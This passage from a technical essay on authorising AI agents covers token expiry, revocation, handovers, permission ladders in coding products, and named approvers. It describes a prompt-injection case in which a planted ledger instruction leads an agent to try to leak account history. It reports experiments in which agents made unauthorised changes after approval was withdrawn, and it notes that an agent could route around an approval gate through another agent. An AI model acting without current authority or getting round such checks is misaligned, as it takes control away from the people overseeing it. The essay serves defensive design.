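Short lifetimes can interrupt long jobs, and people tired of the interruptions may issue longer grants. An agent that takes nine hours to move a company's records to a new database would need 18 half-hour tokens. An engineer who had to approve each one would probably ask for a 24-hour token next time, or a permanent one. AWS warns against the similar habit of widening an agent's permissions after access errors without investigating, and never reversing the change.

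This is a good argument against manual renewal but a weaker one against expiry, because a person can approve the migration once and software can then renew the token while the task remains open. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last only five minutes, so refusing to renew one effectively revokes it. The nine-hour job would need 108 of these. According to the paper, renewal adds delay, but if each renewal took a fifth of a second, the total would be about 22 seconds.

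If the server automatically renews every token on request, the agent effectively has standing access. Before each renewal, the server should confirm that the task is still open, that the user still has the relevant rights and that the run is within its maximum length. The owner has to set that maximum with some margin, because a migration that takes ten hours under a nine-hour limit has to continue as a new task and may lose unsaved work.

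Short-lived tokens still have two drawbacks. A token may expire between changes that belong together, such as cancelling an order and creating its replacement, so the harness should check how much time is left before it starts the first change. If the authorisation server fails, every agent that depends on renewal will stop within half an hour. An organisation can reduce that risk by allowing longer token lifetimes for low-risk reading than for deletion or payment.

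### Authority that narrows during a task

An agent can become more dangerous partway through a run, for example when it reads confidential data while it can still send that data out. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet removes permissions when events like this occur. The organisation, not the model, decides in advance which events trigger a removal and which permissions the agent loses.

The ledger job's template also lets it open a support case with the payment processor. The policy treats the processor's report as protected data, which leads to the following steps:

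1. The harness fetches the report but doesn't yet show it to the model.
2. The system changes the task's state from "baseline" to "restricted", which removes access to the processor and its support desk.
3. The harness stops any work begun under the old state, the network closes the affected connections, and each component confirms the change.
4. The harness gives the report to the model. If a confirmation is missing, the model never receives it.

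Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in one of the ledgers to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the harness blocks the attempt, even though the agent had permission to open support cases when the run began. Access has to be removed before the model sees the report, because otherwise the data could escape in the interval.

As with the capability ceiling, nobody can restore the lost permissions during the run, so a genuine support case would need a new task. Silverlock acknowledges that broad rules will block harmless work. The ratchet also can't prevent a leak through a permitted destination that an attacker has compromised.

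Permissions can also end when one part of a task is complete. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested this with Portico, a system that controls what a coding agent can do at each stage. In one task, the agent must add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test, gains access to a second source file when the change requires it, and loses that access once the tests pass.

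The comparison system issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. When agents later tried to reuse a permission from a finished stage, Portico refused all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten, which follows from their designs. The more useful finding is that agents completed the tasks equally well under both systems, although the set of tasks was small and someone had to define in advance what counted as the end of each stage.

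### Permissions that go stale before the action

A permission can expire or be revoked after a system checks it but before the action takes effect. Suppose an agent reads an approval to release a new version of a program, then spends ten minutes preparing the release. The owner withdraws the approval after five minutes. A service that checks only whether the program file has changed will still publish the new version.

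*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly this change. The facts behind it must still be true, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the branch of work that the request came from must not have been cancelled.

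A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. If a service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval is for version 8, both checks pass, the first because of approval 3 and the second because of approval 4. Yet no approval in force covers version 8.

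Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. One OpenClaw flaw let the agent run an approved script after its contents had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Checking the exact request just before carrying it out addresses both problems.

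A separate experiment tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. The prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. Agents received a notice, a tool for checking the current status, or neither. The table shows how many of the 36 runs in each condition finished with an unauthorised change. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that its provider's safety filter refused.

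| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because agents could not have discovered some of the changes. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authorisation in 8 of those 14 cases. The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice. The status tool helped only when a model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12.

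Notices that approval has been withdrawn may arrive late, so the service itself has to check for current approval and block the action if there is none. In two coding tasks, the three stronger models tried to publish 12 releases after the owner had silently withdrawn approval, and a service without this check published all 12. When the researcher repeated the tasks with the check in place, the service published none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent released its work to a staging system instead, as its instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

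Checking and acting in one step is harder when different services hold the approval and the resource. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a single-use reservation for the exact change. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the change can happen at most

τ + 2ε

seconds after the service issues the reservation. With a five-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 5.2 seconds. Withdrawing the approval during that time doesn't cancel the reservation, so a small gap remains.

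Agents working at the same time can create a similar gap. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a budget allows 10 credits and agents have already spent 9. Two requests then arrive together, each for one credit. The system checks each request against the 9 credits already spent, so it approves both and the total reaches 11. A slow human review leaves more time for this to happen, so the system should check the total again when the reviewer answers.

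### Revoking access and testing the result

Revocation is harder than expiry because information about it has to reach every system that accepts the credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes between two designs. Some tokens are references that a service looks up with the authorisation server each time, so revocation takes effect on the next request. Others contain the permissions themselves, so the service can check them without contacting the server. Such a token can keep working after revocation until it expires, unless the organisation has another way to notify the service. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares the problem to a processor working from an out-of-date copy of shared memory. An agent that makes two calls a second could make up to 600 more after revocation if its token lasts five minutes.

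Revoking only an access token may achieve little, because the agent may still be able to get another with the refresh token. Revoking the refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same authorisation, if the server supports this. Ping Identity's documentation page */oauth2/token/revoke* warns that tokens from separate authorisations need separate revocation. Jones and colleagues say that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them, so revoking the first may leave the second working. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation along chains of such exchanges "largely unsolved".

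A success message from the server is weak evidence that a token has been revoked. Under the OAuth standard, the server sends the same success code even if the token was invalid to begin with, for example because someone mistyped it. The software may also have a bug. In *Improves conformance to RFC 7009*, Pfeiffer proposed a fix for a component of the website system Drupal that reported success when asked to revoke an access token but left the token working.

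Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system puts a message in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway that accepts the credential starts refusing it.
6. The target systems show no further changes made with it.

In their main experiment, two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, but that receiver still acknowledged and stored the message. Its four gateways then accepted all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total. That share reflects how the researchers divided the calls and does not measure how often revocation fails in practice. But an administrator who looked only at the first four stages would have seen a complete success.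 In a further test with a working agent, the same kind of broken connection let through 344 calls after revocation, and those calls made 145 changes. When the connection worked, the gateways refused every call.

An organisation can test its own revocation in a similar way. Before revoking anything, it makes a harmless call with each credential through every service that accepts it. After revoking, it repeats those calls, tries to renew access with the refresh token, and tries any tokens that sub-agents hold. Each service should refuse the old credentials but still accept a different, valid one, because a crashed service would refuse both. The organisation also checks the target systems' own records for changes. Microsoft recommends practising revocation as routinely as teams test other features.

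Stopping the agent isn't enough either, because work it has started can continue without it. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service. The controller receives confirmation of cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit, but another worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. In their tests, a scheduled action went ahead when the controller only sent a cancellation, and also when it only stopped issuing new authority. The service refused the action when it had also been told to reject the old authority. If the controller can't establish whether work remains, Zhu and Wang record the result as "indeterminate" and don't count a timeout as success.

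### Four kinds of handover

A handover happens when a task ends, an owner leaves, a supplier delivers a system or one agent passes work to another, and each case leaves different credentials behind.

| Handover | Revoke or delete | Reissue | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Access and refresh tokens, temporary roles, sub-agents' rights, copied secrets, queued and scheduled work | Nothing | Old credentials fail, and nothing happens at the next scheduled time |
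| Owner leaves | Tokens based on the owner's authority, including refresh tokens and sub-agents' rights, and secrets the owner could have copied | Secrets, task templates and the record of who owns the agent | Old credentials fail, and the agent works under its new owner |
| Supplier hands a system to its client | The supplier's accounts, access and refresh tokens, keys and support access, and the rights of sub-agents on its systems | Every secret and key, created by the client | Old credentials fail from outside the client's network, and the system runs without the supplier |
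| One agent passes work to another | The first agent's access and refresh tokens for that work, secrets in shared notes, and its sub-agents' rights | A new grant for the second agent and for any sub-agent it keeps | The first agent fails, the second works only within its grant, and unrelated work continues |

AWS recommends revoking elevated permissions automatically when the operation completes or the session expires. The order of shutdown can also matter. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so somebody has to disable that task before stopping the agent. This requires a record of everything the agent started, scheduled or delegated, and of the permissions it used.

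An owner's departure is easier to miss because the agent may carry on as before. In an example from Okta, an auditor asks about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and its owner left on day 30. The only explanation is that its token was valid for 90 days. An agent that borrows its owner's authority may stop when the company closes the owner's account, but one with its own identity can keep running with nobody responsible for it. The new owner should therefore take over before the old one leaves, and should reapprove the task templates. Microsoft notes that revocation is slow when several agents share a secret, because changing it for one affects the others.

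When a supplier hands over a system, the client should replace all the secrets, including the private keys for bound tokens, because nobody can prove that the supplier has deleted every copy. The client should create new credentials, move the system to them, check the logs for anything still using the old ones, and revoke the old ones last. If it revoked them first, the system might stop working, and somebody under pressure might restore them. Under the OAuth standard, the revocation service accepts a request only from the program that received the token. If that program belongs to the supplier, the client needs the supplier's help or an administrator who can cancel the authorisation directly. A supplier that will provide support after the handover needs a new grant with its own end date.

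When one agent passes work to another, the second agent should receive its own grant. Copying the first agent's token is the easiest method but the worst, because the logs can no longer show which agent acted and nobody can revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's. A token issued through token exchange can list the earlier agents in the chain, but Jones and colleagues specify that services must ignore those names when deciding on access, so the list is useful only to investigators.

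Handover is harder when agents share a sub-agent. Suppose a sub-agent examines photographs for both a refund agent and a warranty agent, and the refund agent hands its work to a replacement. Revoking everything the refund agent delegated could stop the warranty work too, but leaving the sub-agent's access unchanged would let it keep using the refund agent's authority. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the link between the refund agent and the sub-agent. The sub-agent stays active if another valid chain of authority supports it and otherwise loses its access, even when it belongs to a different organisation. Zhu and Wang add that any work the sub-agent continues must switch explicitly to the remaining authority. A test of this handover should therefore confirm that the sub-agent can still open photographs for the warranty agent but no longer for the old refund agent.

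## How permission ladders are built

A grant can list the right actions and expire on time without specifying whether someone must approve an action before the agent takes it. For example, a shop may permit its support agent to issue refunds but still want a person to look at each one first. A permission ladder records these decisions, in practice as a grid that assigns a level of independence to each kind of action.

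One scheme for security teams sorts actions into five classes by their effect:

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up data | Searching a mail log |
| Write | Changes that the agent can reverse by itself | Disabling an account |
| Send | Messages to anyone outside the team | Emailing an employee |
| Spend | Money, paid services and quotas | Buying an analysis of a suspicious file |
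| Delete | Removing something that only a backup could restore, if anything could | Erasing a message from every mailbox |

Actions are classed by their effects, so a tool's name can be misleading. A "delete" command that moves a file to a recycle bin counts as a write, because the agent can move the file back. An "update" command that overwrites the only copy of a record counts as a deletion. Some actions belong to two classes, such as a refund that spends money and also sends the customer an email. The stricter of the two levels should then apply.

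The scheme also has five levels of independence. A level limits an agent only if software enforces it, so the right-hand column gives the minimum enforcement each level requires.

| Level | Who does what | What the software has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | A person does the work | The agent has no tool or credential for the action |
| 1, advisory | The agent drafts and a person acts | The same, so the draft is all the agent can produce |
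| 2, supervised | The agent acts after a person approves | An approval gate holds the exact action and refuses it if no approval comes |
| 3, conditional | The agent acts within limits and a person handles exceptions | Limits on amounts, targets and frequency, checked outside the model |
| 4, independent | The agent acts and a person audits afterwards | The access grant, and a log that the agent can't alter |

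At levels 0 and 1, the agent needs no authority to perform the action. From level 2 up, it has that authority, and the levels differ in when a person becomes involved. Moving an agent from level 1 to level 2 means widening its access grant, whereas moving it from level 2 to level 4 may change only the point at which a person steps in. An agent told to "only draft emails" but holding a working credential for sending them is at level 1 only as long as the model follows that instruction, and the evidence on written limits suggests that it sometimes won't.

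### A worked grid

Suppose a company has an agent that handles phishing emails that employees report. It finds other copies of each email, removes them, and helps anyone who fell for it.

| Action | Class | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mail log for other copies | Read | 4 | The log shows senders, recipients and times but no message text |
| Open those copies in other people's mailboxes | Read | 3 | The mail is private, so the software returns only messages that match the reported one |
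| Move copies to quarantine | Write | 3 | Staff can restore them for 30 days, and the limit is 50 mailboxes per report |
| Disable the account of someone who gave away a password | Write | 2 | An attacker could trick the agent into locking out the people who would respond to the attack |
| Thank the employee who reported the message | Send | 3 | The text is fixed and can go only to that employee |
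| Warn a customer whose name the attacker used | Send | 1 | Nobody can recall the message, and a mistake could damage the relationship |
| Have a paid service analyse an attachment | Spend | 3 | The limit is $20 a day, and only files that came from outside may leave the company |
| Erase the quarantined copies for good | Delete | 2 | Investigators may need them, and nobody could get them back |

A single level for the whole agent would fit this job badly, because at level 1 a person would have to run every log search by hand, and at level 3 the agent could write to customers by itself. If employees report 40 messages a day and each needs a log search, a quarantine and a reply, the grid lets 120 routine actions go ahead and might leave three or four for a person to approve.

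Although both kinds of write are reversible, they are also at different levels because one is much more useful to an attacker. The five classes are a starting point, and an organisation has to split any class whose members differ in a way that matters.

### What decides the level

Five criteria do most of the work in this grid: whether somebody can undo the action, how much it could damage, how sensitive the data is, whether it affects outsiders, and whether the agent has been reading text that an attacker could have written. A simple way to combine them is to let each one set a maximum and take the lowest:

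level = min(reversibility, blast radius, data, outsiders, untrusted text)

For quarantine, reversibility alone would allow level 4. But a badly written search could match half the company's mail, so blast radius allows only 3. The agent is also working from a message an attacker wrote, which again limits it to 3. If the other two criteria allow 4, the result is min(4, 3, 4, 4, 3) = 3. An average would give 3.6, which would be rounded up to 4.

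Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as the data it changes. An administrator can re-enable an account in seconds, but its owner may have missed a deadline in the meantime. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a rough test of reversibility. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex checks at launch whether a folder is under version control, for example with git. If so, it recommends a setting that lets it edit files there without asking. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access. The test is sensible, although git can restore only the versions that somebody has saved in it.

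The blast radius of a call depends on its arguments as much as on the tool. The same function can move one message or 50,000, so the grid's limit is a number of mailboxes. An action with a wide blast radius needs approval no matter how confident the agent appears.

Sensitivity matters most for reading, which people tend to treat as harmless. The PocketOS agent gained power over a whole hosting account by reading a file that contained a token. Coding products now have separate permissions for reading. Cursor has a setting for files outside the project folder, though by default the agent may read them without asking. In an interactive session, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requests approval the first time it uses a file-reading tool outside the working folders, even at a permission level that otherwise allows reads without approval.

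An action that affects outsiders gets a lower permission level because the organisation can't repair the damage by itself. It can restore its own files but can't make a customer forget an accusation or a wrong price.

Untrusted text matters because it makes an agent's past behaviour a weaker guide to its next action. The phishing agent routinely reads text written by attackers, so its high-impact and irreversible actions should stay at level 2 or have tighter limits. Its searches need limits too, since an attacker could hide an instruction to look for payroll files instead of copies of the message.

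### Making an action recoverable

An organisation can sometimes raise an agent's permission level by replacing an action with one that is easier to undo. The phishing agent needs approval to erase a message but not to quarantine one, although both remove the message from the employee's inbox. Similarly, an agent that manages a firewall can disable an unused rule instead of deleting it.

How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices a mistake in time. Suppose that destroying a genuine message costs £500 on average and restoring one from quarantine costs £5. If somebody notices a wrong quarantine with probability *d* before the 30 days run out, the average cost of an error is

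*d* × £5 + (1 − *d*) × £500

If *d* is 0.9, an error costs £54.50, about a ninth of its cost without quarantine. If *d* is 0.3, it costs £351.50, and the case for a higher level is much weaker. Telling employees about each quarantined message might therefore help more than extending the quarantine from 30 days to 60.

The agent also must not be able to destroy what is needed to undo its actions. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the volume appeared to delete its backups too. If the phishing agent could empty the quarantine unattended, the quarantine would no longer be a reason to let it act alone, so the grid keeps permanent erasure at level 2.

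### Ladders in four products

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists build and run large computations on shared computers. The system's permission ladder has three levels. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent applies changes but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

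At the middle level, the agent can read, and can edit the user's own workflow and data folders, without approval. It always needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because it could otherwise edit its own configuration and loosen its permissions. It also needs approval each time it submits a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

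Thareja and colleagues say they have not moved any class of action to autopilot. In the five-level scheme, though, reading is already at level 4 and editing project files is at level 3, so the word "approve" covers different levels for different kinds of action.

Claude Code has six permission modes, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each allows without a prompt. Manual mode allows only reads. The `acceptEdits` mode also allows file edits and common file commands. According to Anthropic, these commands include `rm`, which deletes files, as long as the files are in the working folder. A user who turns this mode on thinking it only permits writing therefore also permits some deletion.

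In auto mode, a classifier reviews most commands in place of the user. By default, it blocks production releases, mass deletion from cloud storage, permission grants and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It lets Claude delete jobs that Claude created earlier in the session. It also allows code pushes to a project's main branch, subject to checks on their content. A company whose main branch is released straight to customers would need to add its own rule to require a prompt before those pushes. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

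Codex uses a sandbox to limit which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and a separate approval policy to determine when the agent must stop and ask. Permission ladders tend to merge these two controls. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions, lists three current modes. In "Ask for approval", Codex can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, but it asks before it uses the internet or leaves the folder. "Auto-review" keeps the same boundary but sends those requests to a reviewing model. "Full access" removes both controls.

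Cursor also offers three modes. "Allowlist" runs calls the user has listed. "Auto-review" runs listed calls, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. "Run Everything" runs every call.

| Product and mode | What runs without asking a person | What stops the rest |
|---|---|---|
| PegasusAI Studio, approve | Reads, and edits in the user's project folders | A prompt to the user |
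| Claude Code, Manual | Reads | A prompt to the user |
| Claude Code, auto | Reads, edits in the working folder, and whatever the classifier passes | The classifier |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Reads and actions approved in advance | Automatic refusal |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Explicit rules and a few built-in checks |
| Codex, Ask for approval | Work inside the project folder, without internet access | A sandbox, then a prompt |
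| Codex, Auto-review | The same, and whatever the reviewing model passes | The same sandbox, then the reviewing model |
| Codex, Full access | Everything | Nothing |
| Cursor, Allowlist | Listed calls, and sandboxed commands if the user turns that on | A prompt to the user |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Listed calls, sandboxed commands, and whatever the classifier passes | The sandbox and the classifier, which may ask the user |
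| Cursor, Run Everything | Everything | Nothing |

How often an agent asks for permission is a poor measure of how much it can do. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode never prompts the user, but it is among the strictest modes because it denies any action that hasn't been approved in advance. Codex can similarly run in a read-only sandbox with approval prompts turned off, which suits automated checks because the agent can inspect a project but can't change it.

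None of these products has a switch for "send" or "spend". Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and a single command, `curl`, can read a web page, upload a file or place an order, so the tool's name doesn't show which class of action it is performing. The products instead rely on where the command runs. The default sandbox in Codex has no network access, so a shell command can't send or spend anything unless Codex requests permission to run it outside the sandbox. For connected services, OpenAI relies partly on labels. Codex always requests approval before calling a tool that its developer has marked as destructive, but this rule gives no protection if the developer forgot to mark the tool.

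Custom rules can come closer to a grid that sets access separately for each resource. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a feature still in beta, gives an example profile that lets Codex write to a project but only read its environment settings. The profile blocks Codex from reading or writing files whose names end in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, and lists the internet addresses that commands may reach.

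The means of enforcement differ in strength. An operating-system sandbox blocks writes outside the folder whatever the model tries to do. A classifier can misjudge a call, and Cursor describes its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, which announced the feature, advises anyone who wants strict control to use the allowlist and approve other calls personally. An instruction to the model is the weakest form. Claude Code's plan mode has the agent research and propose changes, and normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But Anthropic says the block doesn't apply in a terminal session where the user has made `bypassPermissions` available. Claude is still instructed not to edit there, but any edit it attempts goes through.

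An organisation should test each permission level by having the agent attempt something just beyond it. If a tool can't enforce a level, the organisation needs to add monitoring or manual checks, or give the agent a lower level. It should also test requests between agents. For example, an agent that handles phishing reports may need approval to erase mail, but it could get around this by asking a clean-up agent that can erase mail without approval.

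### Moving up and down

Under the scheme for security teams, an agent moves up a level only if it has a documented record, the new level has explicit limits, the business has a reason for the change, and the person accountable for the workflow agrees. The organisation identifies that person by name and job title, so a successor inherits the duty.

The record comes mostly from level 2, where people see each proposal before it takes effect. It should cover one kind of action at a time. It should also include the proposals that approvers corrected and the actions that somebody later undid, because a count of approvals alone would partly measure how readily people approve proposals.

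Thareja and colleagues built a system that collects such a record. For every failed computation, it stores whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user reran the computation and how the rerun ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The action they have in mind for promotion is resubmitting a computation after a repair. In one case, the agent worked out why two runs had failed, rebuilt the missing software with the user's approval and resubmitted the job, which then completed all 55 of its steps. That is encouraging, but it is one case that the developers chose, and they had collected no answers from users when they wrote.

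Users can also promote an agent almost by accident. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had chosen the allowlist objected to an "Enable Auto-review" box on an approval prompt. The box was already ticked, and approving a single command without unticking it changed the user's run mode everywhere. Cursor acknowledged that this wasn't clear enough on consent. Claude Code's prompts can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". The label is accurate, but it offers a promotion for the rest of the session to someone deciding on one command. A promotion should be a separate decision, and in an organisation the accountable person should make it.

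Each level also needs an expiry date. In the security teams' scheme, levels 3 and 4 fall back to 2 on that date unless the accountable person renews them. This is less disruptive than the expiry of an access grant, which stops the work, but someone then has to approve each action. At a minute each, the phishing agent's 120 routine actions a day would take two hours to approve, so the owner should review the level before it lapses.

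Demotion needs a trigger set in advance. For example, an organisation might reconsider an agent's level if people undo two of its actions in a quarter. This rule is easy to follow, but its effect depends on how busy the agent is. If people undo every mistake, an agent that makes mistakes in 0.1% of 4,000 actions a quarter will reach two in about 91% of quarters. One that makes mistakes in 2% of 40 actions will reach two in only about 19%, although its error rate is twenty times as high. A count is a reasonable measure of total harm, but a percentage is a better measure of the agent's reliability, and an organisation can use both. For an action such as disabling accounts, one serious error should be enough to reconsider the agent's level.

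Claude Code has a limited form of automatic demotion. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. The user can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the next action. That suits cases where the classifier has wrongly blocked a project's normal actions, but it would be far too quick after an attack.

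An agent's record comes from one combination of model, software and settings, so a change to any of these is a reason to reassess it. Qu and colleagues found that the same model over-reached far more often in some products than in others, so little of a record may carry over from one product to another. The reviewer can change too. For example, Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but users can select a different model.

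A software update can change an agent's permission level without anyone in the organisation deciding to. In September 2026, Claude Code sessions on Enterprise plans started in Manual mode. By late November, with newer versions, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless a setting or some other exception applied. To prevent this, an organisation can set the starting mode itself or turn auto mode off for everyone. OpenAI handled a similar change more safely. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports that a version of Codex released on 20 August 2026 removed a strict policy called "untrusted", and that a session with the old setting now stops with an error, so nobody moves to a looser level without noticing.

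### Whether authority fits on a scale

Numbering the levels from 0 to 4 can suggest that trust is a single quantity that an agent builds up. *Trust Is Not a Score* argues against granting authority in this way. Its proposed rule allows an action only if every mandatory check passes, and it treats an unknown result as a failure. The alternative is to add up the warning signs and allow the action if the total is below a threshold:

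Σ *w* × *m* < τ

Each *m* measures one warning sign, *w* is its weight, and τ is the threshold. The paper takes an example from a vendor's documentation, in which software quarantines a message when the weighted total of three probabilities reaches 0.6. The weight for a request for credentials is 0.45. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for a password therefore adds 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, to the total, and the software lets it through if the other two probabilities are low enough to keep the total below 0.6.

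For warning signs that are either present or absent, the paper proves that the two rules agree on every case exactly when τ is no greater than the smallest weight, provided each sign appears alone in at least one case. The vendor's other weights are 0.30 and 0.25, so τ would have to be 0.25 or less. Any one sign would then be enough to block the message. An additive score with such settings is safe because nothing can offset a warning sign.

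The paper also tested both rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half contained a violation. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score allowed 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked and all 24 that a person should have reviewed. With its best settings, chosen afterward, it matched the strict rule in every case. On 72 attempts to merge code, the paper's full system did no better than a conventional one with the same features. The evidence therefore supports the rule about offsetting more than it supports any product built around it.

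A grid avoids part of this objection, because the phishing agent's excellent log searches don't raise its level for writing to customers. But the same mistake can occur within a cell. A manager might promote an agent with a superb record even though nobody can undo the action, or accept a vague limit because the business case is strong. The conditions for promotion and the criteria for placing an action should both work like the paper's mandatory checks, which is why placement uses the minimum instead of an average. Under the paper's rules, an agent can lose independence when confidence is low but is never excused from a check because confidence is high.

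The level numbers indicate when a person takes part, not how safe the agent is or how accurate that person's judgement is. An agent at level 3 with a firm limit of $20 a day may be safer than one at level 2 whose approver is too busy to read the requests.

### Easy cases and rare dangerous ones

An agent can earn a very good record on work that was never likely to go wrong. Suppose the phishing agent has quarantined messages correctly in 1,000 incidents, of which 995 were ordinary and five involved the mailboxes of people who can authorise large payments. If the true error rate is *q*, setting the chance of *n* correct results in a row, (1 − *q*)^*n*, equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

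*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent handles 1,000 incidents without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%. But if five of those incidents are of the most important kind, we can only be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind is below 45%. To lower that limit to 1%, the agent would have to handle about 300 of them in a row without a mistake, which would take 60 years at five a year.

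Even this is optimistic, because the formula holds only if future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker looks for cases the agent handles badly. Agents also vary a great deal between kinds of work, as Do and colleagues found.

A company can get some of the missing cases from rehearsal, by copying its mail system, planting difficult messages in the copy and seeing what the agent does. The results depend on who writes the messages. After some repairs, the strict rule in *Trust Is Not a Score* allowed none of the 87 violations that its own author had collected. A model from another company then wrote new cases from a description of the policy, without seeing the software, and the rule allowed 35 of 79 violations. Some of those were outside what its checks were meant to catch, but it still missed 16 of the remaining 62. The tuned score missed the same 16, because neither rule can act on a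 warning sign that has no detector.

The objection is therefore right about promotion, but a record is still useful. A thousand good quarantines are decent evidence about ordinary quarantines, so the company can raise the level for those while its software sends cases involving payment authorisers' mailboxes to a person for approval. Those cases may stay at level 2 permanently. Approving five a year takes very little time.

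## What a named approver does

At level 2 of the permission ladder, the phishing agent needs a person's approval before it disables an employee's account, but the level doesn't specify which person. If anyone at the screen can press "approve", the company has a human in the loop, but that person may have no authority to make the decision and no idea whether an attacker is using the account.

A named approver is a specific person who has the authority to allow or refuse a specified kind of high-risk action and is accountable for the decision. The software holds the action at an approval gate until that person decides. The company might name its head of IT security as the approver for disabling accounts. It might name its records manager as the approver for permanently erasing quarantined messages, because the records manager knows which ones investigators may need.

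Many teams send approval requests to a shared channel instead of to a named approver, and any of a dozen people may answer. Each of them can reasonably assume that somebody else has read the request properly. If the answer comes through a shared account, the log doesn't show who gave it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the American standards institute, tells organisations to consider this lack of accountability before they permit shared accounts. *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), from the software vendor behind PromptQL, recommends sending each request to the owner of the outcome and avoiding a generic administrator address. A team can still use a channel to announce the request if the gate accepts an answer only from the named approver.

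In another common arrangement, the user who started the task approves it. In *PegasusAI Studio*, scientists approve the computations their own agents submit. This is reasonable when a mistake mostly affects the scientist's own project. But in a company, the person who started a task may have no authority over what it affects. For example, an employee who reports a phishing email shouldn't decide whether a colleague's account stays open.

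Naming an approver makes the company check that the person has the authority to decide. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide rules on agents, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it, which the approver exercises. The company can also check whether the person knows enough to judge the request. A payroll manager may be senior enough to approve disabling an account but unable to read the sign-in records that would show an intruder.

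After an incident, investigators can ask a named approver what they saw and why they agreed. A log is a poor substitute because, as TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* points out, it shows what an agent did but almost nothing about why.

### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Under separation of duties, the approver should not be someone who requested or prepared the change. For example, NIST's glossary entry *SoD* says that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organisation can enforce the rule statically, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or dynamically, by checking each case. Under the dynamic version, two finance clerks can both prepare and approve payments, as long as neither approves their own.

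*ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, uses a dynamic check. For every version of a document, it requires

approver ≠ author

and this applies even to a senior reviewer. The server makes the comparison when someone tries to publish, so faulty or altered software on the reviewer's computer can't get around it.

With agents, this comparison can pass when it should fail. Suppose Alice starts an agent and it drafts a payment. If the system records the agent as the author, Alice is a different party and may approve the payment. The system therefore has to record who started the agent as well. If *R* is the set of all the people and agents that requested or helped prepare the change, the rule becomes

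approver ∉ *R*

and the system should also reject an approval from any other agent that Alice controls.

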